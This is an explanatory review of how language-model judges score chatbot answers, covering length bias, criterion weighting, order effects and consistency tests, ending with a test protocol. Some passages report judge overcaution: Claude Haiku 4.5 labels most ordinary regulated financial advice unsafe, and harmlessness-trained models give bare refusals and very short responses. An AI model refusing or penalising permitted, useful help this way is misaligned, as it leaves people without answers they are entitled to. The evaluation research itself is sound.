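AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's on 805 requests. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot preferred) = sigmoid(quality + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + difficulty)

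Quality is a single number for the chatbot relative to the baseline, and the difficulty term adjusts for the request. The length difference is positive when the chatbot's answer is longer, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so increasing the length difference from one standard deviation to two has much less effect than increasing it from zero to one. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all requests after removing the length term.

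Suppose quality and difficulty add up to −0.2, φ is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is 1.5 standard deviations longer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1.5), or 0.72, which gives the chatbot a 0.63 probability of winning. Without that term, the probability is 0.45, so the chatbot would be more likely to lose.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told chatbots either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates (%) under each of these instructions and under the standard prompt.

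| Chatbot | Win rate | Detailed | Standard | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. For Claude 2.1, it shrank only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since asking for detail can make an answer better as well as longer. Across 38 chatbots, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement is modest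 (p = 0.07).

A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening the chatbot's answers to requests it handles badly. The regression would attribute the resulting losses to brevity, and removing the length term would remove them from the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of the length coefficient φ.

Deleting the term makes length neutral, which is different from asking for conciseness. A developer who names conciseness presumably wants the shorter of two otherwise equal responses to win, not tie. The formula also treats all extra words alike, so it discounts useful detail along with padding.

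### Padded and truncated answers

Altering the responses can separate the two. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs, each containing a response and a version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded version |
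|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | +0.44 |

Claude's score is a margin of six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o's is a margin of two, so neither is good evidence of a preference for brevity. The three positive scores are stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have raised the two Gemini judges' scores but is less likely to explain Llama's. No humans rated these pairs, and some people might also have found the longer explanations clearer.

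Another 25 pairs compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the full answer, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. A judge that always chose the longer answer would do just as well on this test. But Claude and GPT-4o didn't reward padding, so their results do show that they recognised when an answer was missing something.

None of the prompting strategies in the study consistently reduced the preference for padding. One strategy was a rubric that listed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, but not conciseness.

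### Adding a taste for concision

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, wrote a prompt for an annotator who likes brevity. This "Concision Champion" considers helpfulness, accuracy and relevance, but also prefers the response that is more "direct and to-the-point" and penalises unnecessary verbosity. Four of the study's six other personas consider the level of detail, but this one does not. Its prompt differs from those four in two ways, and both favour shorter responses.

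For each label, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a randomly drawn persona. The "Everyday User" was four times as likely to be drawn as any other persona, so the Concision Champion supplied about one label in ten. If adding the taste for concision switched that persona's choice on a pair to the shorter response and nothing else changed, the expected share of labels for the shorter response would rise by about 0.1.

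In one case, a user asked how to get rid of a neck rash. One response listed creams and home remedies, and the other said only to see an allergist. The annotations split evenly. The personas may have disagreed about brevity, but the annotator also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary between runs. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge could learn to predict how the labels split. They didn't break the choices down by persona, so the effect of the concision prompt is unknown.

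No published experiment appears to add or remove only a conciseness criterion while keeping the responses and the rest of the prompt the same. In the closest work, Jia and colleagues replaced whole sets of criteria, and Guo and colleagues explicitly told the annotator to prefer shorter responses. The judge that marked compressed responses down by 63% already had conciseness among its criteria, and there was no matching run without it. Running the Concision Champion prompt with and without its sentence about concision, on both padded and usefully detailed responses, would isolate the effect. Even without that sentence, the prompt might favor brevity somewhat, because some definitions of helpfulness include conciseness.

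### Weights that depend on the request

Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to settle with one rule, because the right balance depends on what the user wants. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, had the annotator choose the balance for each request. Their chatbots answer questions about images. GPT-4o, the annotator, reads six responses to a request and scores each from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It then picks one of five weightings:

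| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | The request is completely harmless |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | The request is mostly harmless |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The request is controversial or in a grey area, and the responses present a clear trade-off |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | The request clearly involves some risk |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | The request is for something explicitly dangerous, illegal or severely unethical |

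Suppose response A answers fully but includes something risky, scoring 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. Response B declines, explains the danger and suggests an alternative, scoring 0 and 2. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A wins by 1.1 to 0.6. With equal weights, B wins by 1.0 to 0.5. A wins only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, so the label depends on whether GPT-4o classifies the request as "mostly harmless" or as a grey area.

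The score descriptions also discourage bare refusals. "I cannot help with that" gets 0 for harmlessness, while a refusal that explains the risks and guides the user to a safer option can get 2. The harmlessness prompt that He and colleagues used did not distinguish between these two kinds of refusal, and their models' responses became very short.

The weighting also depends on the set of responses. For example, a "mostly harmless" case can become one that needs equal weights when a risky but helpful answer appears beside a safe but useless one. Adding or removing a third response could therefore change which of two others is preferred.

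GPT-4o repeats the procedure five times with the responses in random order. A majority vote determines the scores, and the researchers then shift the weights towards the criterion on which the five ratings agree more. If the weights already favour helpfulness and the harmlessness ratings vary more, harmlessness loses even more weight. This treats disagreement as noise, but ratings of harm may also vary because a response is borderline. In those cases, the adjustment reduces the weight on harmlessness when the risk is hardest to assess.

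The weights varied by topic. The average weight on helpfulness was 0.27 for requests about sexual crimes and 0.62 for requests about discriminatory depictions. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model trained with the full method beat the original model in 63% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. GPT-4o both wrote the training labels and judged these comparisons. The training also included a separate stage to help the model recognise dangerous images.

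Wen and colleagues did not test their changing weights against fixed ones. Their closest comparison is with a method that sets a fixed limit on harm, which they ran with their own reward models. That method scored 47% and 58% on the same benchmark, but it also used a different training algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the weights.

### Agreement on six safety criteria

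Weighting criteria cannot reliably settle a conflict between them if judges disagree about a criterion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about single responses from GPT-4o mini: whether the response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings and took account of cultural cues. One set of 300 English requests concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Another 56 requests involved more obvious harms, including violence and crime.

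The table shows agreement between the judges, again measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed about safety 74% of the time, no more than expected by chance given how often each answer occurred. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe because it treated any such advice from a language model as unsafe. The other judges called most of them safe. If the prompt put safety first, Haiku would tend to prefer a refusal to a useful answer about a loan, while another judge might rate the two as equally safe and choose the useful answer.

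The criteria could also conflict within a single judgement. In a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's output, the researchers found safety problems noted under helpfulness or warnings for responses that were still marked as safe. A rule that gives priority to the "safe" verdict would miss those problems.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, and it didn't ask the judges to choose between two responses.

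### Four ways to settle a conflict

A developer can leave a conflict to the judge, state a priority, put numerical weights in the prompt, or have each criterion judged separately and combine the results outside the model. The kettle pair, with invented scores, shows how this choice affects the label. Suppose both responses score 5 out of 5 for accuracy. The two-sentence response A scores 2 for detail and 5 for conciseness, and the eight-step response B scores 4 for detail and 3 for conciseness.

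If the prompt only lists the three criteria, the judge can choose either response without breaking an instruction. A judge with the invented weights used at the start would choose B, but another judge with the same prompt might choose A.

If the prompt instead ranks accuracy first, then conciseness, then detail, A wins because the two responses are equally accurate and A is more concise. This rule is easy to state and check, but it ignores the size of the differences. A would still win if it were only slightly more concise and B were far more useful.

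With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for detail and 0.2 for conciseness, A gets 2.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 4.1 and B gets 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 4.3. B wins if the judge does the calculation and follows the result.

In the fourth method, the judge scores each criterion in a separate call and a program computes the same sum, so B wins again. If B had scored 2 instead of 3 for conciseness, the responses would have tied at 4.1. The developer can save the scores and try another rule without running the judge again. The program can also decline to choose when the weights are too uncertain. If the developer knows only that the weight on detail should be between 0.1 and 0.4, and that the weights on detail and conciseness should add up to 0.5, A's lead ranges from +0.6 to −0.6 and either response could win. Raising the minimum weight on detail to 0.3 narrows the range to between −0.2 and −0.6, so B wins.

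| Method | Label for the kettle pair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the judge | A or B | Tested. Pan and colleagues found choices with no stated trade-off; in Clifford and colleagues' test, this method matched people slightly more often than a majority vote over the criteria |
| State a priority | A | Tested. A ranked principle worked best in Yu and colleagues' comparison |
| State weights in the prompt | B | No direct test found |
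| Judge separately and combine outside | B | Tested. Fitted weights beat a list of named criteria for three of Cao and colleagues' four judges and tied for the fourth |

No study in the table compares all four methods on the same pairs. Yu and colleagues tested priorities on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where putting correctness first was bound to help if the judge could recognise the correct answer. Their test therefore provides little evidence about pairs like the kettle one, in which both responses are correct. Pragma-VL uses numerical weights, but the annotator only selects them and a separate calculation applies them. Pan and colleagues' results with written reasoning suggest that current models could follow explicit weights given exact scores, though the rule in that experiment prohibited weights.

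Combining scores outside the model ensures that they are combined correctly, but the scores themselves may still be wrong. Pan and colleagues showed this with human ratings alone, using a dataset in which people compared responses on several criteria and overall. They named a winner only when one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they applied this rule to a rater's own criterion judgements, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other raters' judgements instead, the rate was 28.8%.

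On a second human dataset, they allowed some trade-offs by setting limits on the weights, which produced a winner for another 2.5% of pairs. The rule disagreed with people on 3.9% of those pairs, compared with 0.9% of the pairs in which one response was at least as good on every criterion.

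## Repeating the judgement with criteria reordered, added or separated

When a program combines separate scores, each score should depend only on the response and its own criterion. If the score for conciseness drops because the prompt also lists detail as a criterion, the weights no longer give each criterion the influence the developer intended. Researchers check for this problem by repeating a judgement after changing something that should not affect it.

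### What a consistency test measures

The researcher keeps the judge, the responses and one target criterion fixed, changes another part of the prompt, and counts how often the judgement on the target criterion changes. With the kettle pair, the judge could pick the more concise response, then pick again after the researcher adds accuracy and detail to the list of criteria. The responses and the meaning of "concise" haven't changed, so the judge should pick the same response both times. The test needs no human labels because it only compares the judge's answers with each other.

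Rerunning the identical prompt measures only random variation, which serves as the baseline here, as it did for Weng and colleagues' reworded safety policies. A judge can give the same result on every rerun and still fail the consistency test, for example if it always marks conciseness harshly after discussing detail.

### The same criterion in different lists

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* states the requirement formally. Let M(c, R)[r] be the judge's verdict on criterion r when it reads conversation c with the list of criteria R. Then

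M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all lists R and R′ that contain r

In other words, the verdict on a criterion should be the same in any list that includes it. The paper calls violations of this rule rubric interference, another name for criterion interference, and tests for them in four ways:

| Test | Change to the list | Verdicts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | One criterion becomes the full list | Separate and joint |
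| Subsetting | A short list becomes a longer one that contains it | Short list and long list |
| Reordering | The same criteria appear in a new order | Different orders |
| Unrelated additions | Criteria from other conversations join the list | Before and after |

The judges were four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on HealthBench's medical conversations, scores from 0 to 4 on scientific answers in ResearchQA, and scores from 1 to 5 for three skills in FLASK, a set of general instructions. No list had more than ten criteria.

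In the expansion test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged the criteria both together and separately, and the two sets of verdicts fully matched for only 36% of HealthBench samples. The test set was a tenth of 500 conversations, so this is probably 18 out of 50. Reruns with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time.

The gap between 36% and 98% exaggerates the problem, because the first figure counts only whole lists that match, while the second appears to count single verdicts. When verdicts are counted singly, 88.7% matched between joint and separate judging. If ten verdicts each matched independently with that probability, all ten would match 30% of the time (0.887^10), compared with 82% if each matched with 98% probability. Joint judging therefore changed about one verdict in nine, far more than the noise from a rerun, which changed at most one in fifty.

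Agreement was lower where the judge gave scores, at 72.0% on ResearchQA and 70.1% on FLASK, partly because a five-point scale leaves more room for small differences. On ResearchQA, the average difference between the Qwen model's joint and separate scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, the number of criteria hardly mattered for this model, whose joint verdicts matched 89.5% of its separate ones with two criteria and 88.4% with eight.

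Reordering the criteria and adding unrelated ones had effects of similar size. When the criteria were reordered, the same model's verdicts agreed 90.0% of the time on HealthBench and 74.0% on ResearchQA. When unrelated criteria were added at a ratio of 40%, agreement was 89.2% and 72.6%, respectively.

A total score can hide interference between criteria, as one FLASK example shows. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged a short answer that named a business term without citing a source. It gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when scoring each skill separately, but 4, 2 and 4 when scoring all three together. Both sets add up to 10, so the change would not affect a pipeline that uses the total, but one that gives priority to factuality could prefer a different response.

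The judge's earlier comments are a plausible source of interference. In ten ResearchQA examples, the researchers measured which parts of the text the judge attended to as it wrote each analysis. While analysing the second criterion, it directed about 17% of the measured attention to its analysis of the first. This shows that the judge was using the first analysis, but doesn't prove that the first analysis influenced the second.

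### Training a judge on its own separate verdicts

The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to treat each criterion in a list as it would treat that criterion alone. It needs no human labels or stronger model:

1. The judge assesses all the criteria in one reply, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt and gives its own probabilities for every next token.
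3. Training moves the judge's probabilities, computed with the full list in view, towards the teacher's.
4. On verdicts and formatting, the teacher sees the full list too, and a separate term in the training keeps the judge close to it. Without this term, the judge soon lost the ability to produce the required format.

This is self-distillation, because the judge learns from a teacher that is a version of itself. After each step, the teacher's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the judge's, so the teacher changes slowly. The training also shuffles the list of criteria and sometimes adds unrelated ones.

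The table shows the share of test samples on which every joint verdict matched the separate one, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

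Some of the improvement carried over to new data. After training on ResearchQA alone, agreement between the 14-billion-parameter model's single joint verdicts and its separate verdicts rose from 72.2% to 82.0% on FLASK and from 87.4% to 89.0% on HealthBench. The trained judges also wrote longer replies, with the smallest Qwen model's HealthBench average growing from 405 to 611 tokens. Fuller analysis may therefore account for part of the gain, and the extra length reduces the computation saved by judging everything in one call.

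Training did not help the largest model on HealthBench, where agreement on single verdicts fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers note that this model was already fairly consistent there and that yes-or-no verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores. The method also worked less well when the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in a hidden block before answering. Full matches on ResearchQA then rose only from 22% to 29%, probably because the model moved back and forth between criteria and the program could not cleanly divide its reasoning among them.

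A third disappointing result is that, on HealthBench, training reduced the smallest Qwen model's agreement with GPT-4.1 on joint verdicts from 77.3% to 73.1%. Its separate verdicts had agreed only 72.9% of the time before training, so if GPT-4.1 is a fair reference, training pulled the joint verdicts towards less accurate ones. Llama's joint verdicts also started out better than its separate ones, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 2.9 points. The two larger Qwen models gained 1.1 and 0.4 points.

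Judging each criterion separately is a convenient standard but not always the right one. The researchers acknowledge that a related criterion may give the judge useful context, which their method can't distinguish from harmful interference.

Ordinary fine-tuning on separate verdicts joined into one reply worked about as well as SARA on ResearchQA (90.9% agreement compared with 90.0%), but it changed the judge's separate verdicts more. After ordinary fine-tuning, 89.2% of them matched the original model's, compared with 92.5% after SARA.

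### Changing the order of the criteria

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied the order of criteria in more detail. Six open judges scored 96 stories from the HANNA collection on six criteria, including surprise and empathy, and 400 SummEval summaries on four. Each judge gave all its scores in one reply, without explanations. The researchers rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards so that each appeared in every position equally often.

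They then tested, for each judge and criterion, whether the same texts received different scores depending on the criterion's position. Of the 60 tests, 58 were statistically significant, compared with about three expected by chance alone. The table shows the gap in average score between a criterion's best and worst positions, on a five-point scale.

| Judge | HANNA, average gap | HANNA, largest gap | SummEval, average gap | SummEval, largest gap |
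|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The direction of the effect depended on the judge and the criterion. For example, the smaller Qwen3.5 scored stories 0.52 points above its average for engagement when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth. The judge also scores the first criterion before any other, so some of the apparent effect of position may be interference from scores it has already given.

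A shift of 0.80 points matters a great deal to someone who uses the scores directly, for instance to reject any summary below 4. It may matter much less for preference labels, which can flip only if the order affects the two responses' scores differently. An average shift doesn't measure how often that happens.

To test whether averaging helps, Xu and colleagues scored every text 12 times on HANNA and 8 times on SummEval, with the criteria in balanced orders, random orders or one fixed order. Balanced and random orders gave average correlations with human ratings within 0.02 of each other for every judge, so a developer can just shuffle the criteria. Balanced orders did better than the fixed order in 6 of 12 cases by a statistically significant margin. The largest gain was for the smaller GPT-OSS on HANNA, from 0.20 to 0.29, while the larger Qwen3.5 rose only from 0.330 to 0.337.

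Different orders produce different errors, and averaging reduces those errors even if no position is favoured overall, so the gain doesn't have to come from cancelling a bias. Repeating one order averages out very little, because the judges ran at temperature zero and give nearly the same scores each time.

The same paper also covers the order of the score descriptions within one criterion. A prompt can describe the scores from 1 to 5 or in another order. If each description appears equally often in each position, each position should be chosen 20% of the time. The larger Gemma 3 chose the option listed last 29% of the time on HANNA and 31% on SummEval, while the smaller GPT-OSS favoured the first. Using three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation that using ten gave, and using five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave 8%.

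Because of this distinction, the paper's most striking result is not evidence about criterion order. Changing the order replaced the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts, which Xu and colleagues discuss as a consequence of reordering criteria. But two of the three datasets, MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, use a single overall score and have no criteria to reorder, so their reversals, on 15% to 36% of prompts, must come from the order of the score descriptions. The third dataset, SummEval, had reversals on 26% to 41% of prompts. It was part of both experiments, and the paper doesn't specify which kind of order changed there.

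Ties may also have inflated it. A judge that repeats one order at temperature zero gives mostly whole-number scores, so two of the four candidates often share first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break the tie, which can look like a reversal even if the judge never ranked one candidate above the other.

### Stability under trivial edits

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested smaller changes. They made three variants of each prompt, one with typing errors in a few words, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs and adjectives. They deliberately did not reorder the criteria, because they consider a reordered prompt a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Their results therefore can't confirm or contradict the order experiments.

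Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here each response takes the place of a student and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

P(score of at least k) = sigmoid(α × (θ − β_k))

A response's quality, θ, is the same under every version of the prompt. Each version has its own thresholds β_k, the quality needed for a score of k, and its own α, which determines how sharply its scores separate good responses from bad ones.

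To measure stability, the researchers group the responses by the score they received under one version and calculate how much θ varies within each group. Little variation means that responses with the same score are of similar quality. They average this over the groups, repeat it for the other versions, and calculate

C_V = standard deviation of the averages / mean of the averages

With averages of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20 for the four versions, C_V is about 0.07. Choi and colleagues treat values up to 0.10 as acceptable. They also look for a marginal reliability of at least 0.70, which is the share of the variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates. None of the seven judges they tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, met both standards on every criterion.

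They then gave the judges longer descriptions of five criteria for chatbot dialogue, such as naturalness and groundedness. This usually made the scores more stable but not more informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, C_V fell on all five criteria (from 0.29 to 0.12 for naturalness, for example), while reliability changed by no more than 0.03. But Llama 4 Scout's scores for naturalness became less stable, with C_V rising from 0.33 to 0.44, and GPT-4o's reliability on that criterion rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

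Each C_V is calculated from only four versions of a prompt, so small differences between values mean little. The prompts as printed also give two scales for naturalness, 1 to 5 in the instructions and 1 to 3 in the output format, and this inconsistency may have caused some of the instability.

C_V also does not detect one kind of inconsistency. Suppose every response scored 2 or more, and a typing error makes the judge deduct one point from each. The groups still contain the same responses, only with different scores, so C_V is zero. A test of this kind should also report how many scores changed.

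### One call for the whole list or one for each criterion

Judging each criterion separately avoids interference between criteria but not the halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole response each time. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate and joint judging using more recent judges. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 1,021 texts from seven public benchmarks with human ratings, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole list at once. Each judge made 5,003 judgements in each mode.

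| Judge | Changed between modes | Changed on an identical rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

The reruns covered about a tenth of the texts. The excess is calculated from both modes on those texts alone, so it differs slightly from the first column minus the second. All three excesses are statistically distinguishable from zero. But over half of the raw changes would have occurred on a rerun, so a developer who skipped the rerun would greatly overestimate the effect of joint judging. The two modes also ran eight days apart, so changes to the models or their servers may have contributed.

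Despite these changes, neither mode was clearly more accurate. The researchers divided the texts into nine sets, which gives 27 comparisons for the three judges. Accuracy differed significantly in four, two in each direction:

| Judge and texts | Accuracy, one criterion at a time | Change with the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, English learners' essays | 14.1% | +5.9 points |
| Gemini, English learners' essays | 29.8% | +6.1 points |
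| Luna, answers to long-form questions | 71.6% | −5.3 points |
| Gemini, chatbot replies in HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains on essays remained significant after correcting for 27 comparisons. They may reflect more generous scoring rather than better judgement, since Luna had scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters, and 1.05 levels below when given the whole list. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell on cohesion, from 44.6% to 32.6%.

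Judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging the whole list at once, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost is for the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge writes about every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for instructions repeated across requests.

Judging each criterion separately gives the developer one score per criterion but no overall verdict. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to combine the scores of ten judges, each with one criterion, such as truthfulness, conciseness or harmlessness, to predict an overall score from 0 to 10. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variation in the overall scores, and a fitted model that could weight each criterion differently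 explained 57.5%. The best single judge's scores explained 35.3%.

Much of the fitted model's advantage came from matching the scale of the target. Fitting only a straight line to a simple summary of the scores raised the figure to 54.4%. A rising line rescales the scores without changing which of two responses scores higher, so that part of the gain would not improve preference labels. The target scores also came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the fitted weights reflect those personas and may not suit real users.

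### Repeating the same mistake

A judge can pass every test so far and still be wrong. On HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch included a rule that ignores the response and always gives the same scores. It matched the human rating 60.0% of the time, while the three judges matched it 39% to 55% of the time in either mode. The rule's scores stay the same when criteria are reordered or added, or when the judgement is rerun, but they are useless for preference labels because every comparison is a tie.

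Real judges can be consistently wrong too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgements. Two judges already in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a position bias above 0.10, which it classes as severe. A preference for the first response repeats on every rerun, which partly explains the high reliability. Judges also moved by up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one kind of data may do poorly on another.

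The audit found very little verbosity bias (below 0.011 for every judge), whereas the padded answers in *Judging the Judges* produced scores as high as 0.44. The two measures may not be equivalent, and the audit used only one comparison prompt.

Norman and colleagues also warn against judging agreement by the raw percentage, which includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

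On MT-Bench, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement with the reference labels. The correction also matters for consistency tests. If a judge marks 95% of responses as safe under each of two prompts, the two sets of verdicts would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

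Agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text, and checked what their three language-model judges had answered. In 96% of cases, the judges had given the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed with one another on many of these items, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

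### A short test protocol

A developer who wants preference labels can combine the useful parts of these studies in the following procedure. It requires some human labels and, with five criteria, a few dozen model calls per pair of responses.

1. **Choose the pairs.** Take at least 200 pairs from the data the judge will label, and include many in which the criteria favour different responses. If one response is better on everything, a judge can ignore the criteria and still look consistent. Have people label each criterion on a subset.
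2. **Measure the noise.** Run the planned prompt twice without changes, on the same day and with the same settings. Use both response orders here and in every later step, so that position bias doesn't pass for an effect of the criteria.
3. **Separate the criteria.** Judge each criterion in its own call and compare the labels with those from the full list.
4. **Shuffle the list.** Use at least three random orders of the criteria and keep everything else the same. If the prompt describes each score, vary the order of those descriptions in a separate run.
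5. **Add and remove criteria.** Add one that has nothing to do with the request, then remove one that does, and check the labels on the criteria that remain.
6. **Count the changes.** For each criterion, subtract the share of labels that changed on the rerun from the share that changed in the test. Report kappa as well, and record whether the changes mostly favour one side, such as the longer response. Do the same for the overall verdict after steps 2 and 4. With 200 pairs and a change rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate is about two points, so an excess of one or two points means little.
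7. **Check accuracy.** Compare every version with the human labels, and prefer the more accurate prompt even if another is slightly more consistent.
8. **Fix what failed.** If order matters, average over three to five random orders. If the other criteria on the list matter and separate calls are more accurate, use separate calls and write down the rule for combining the results before looking at which responses win.
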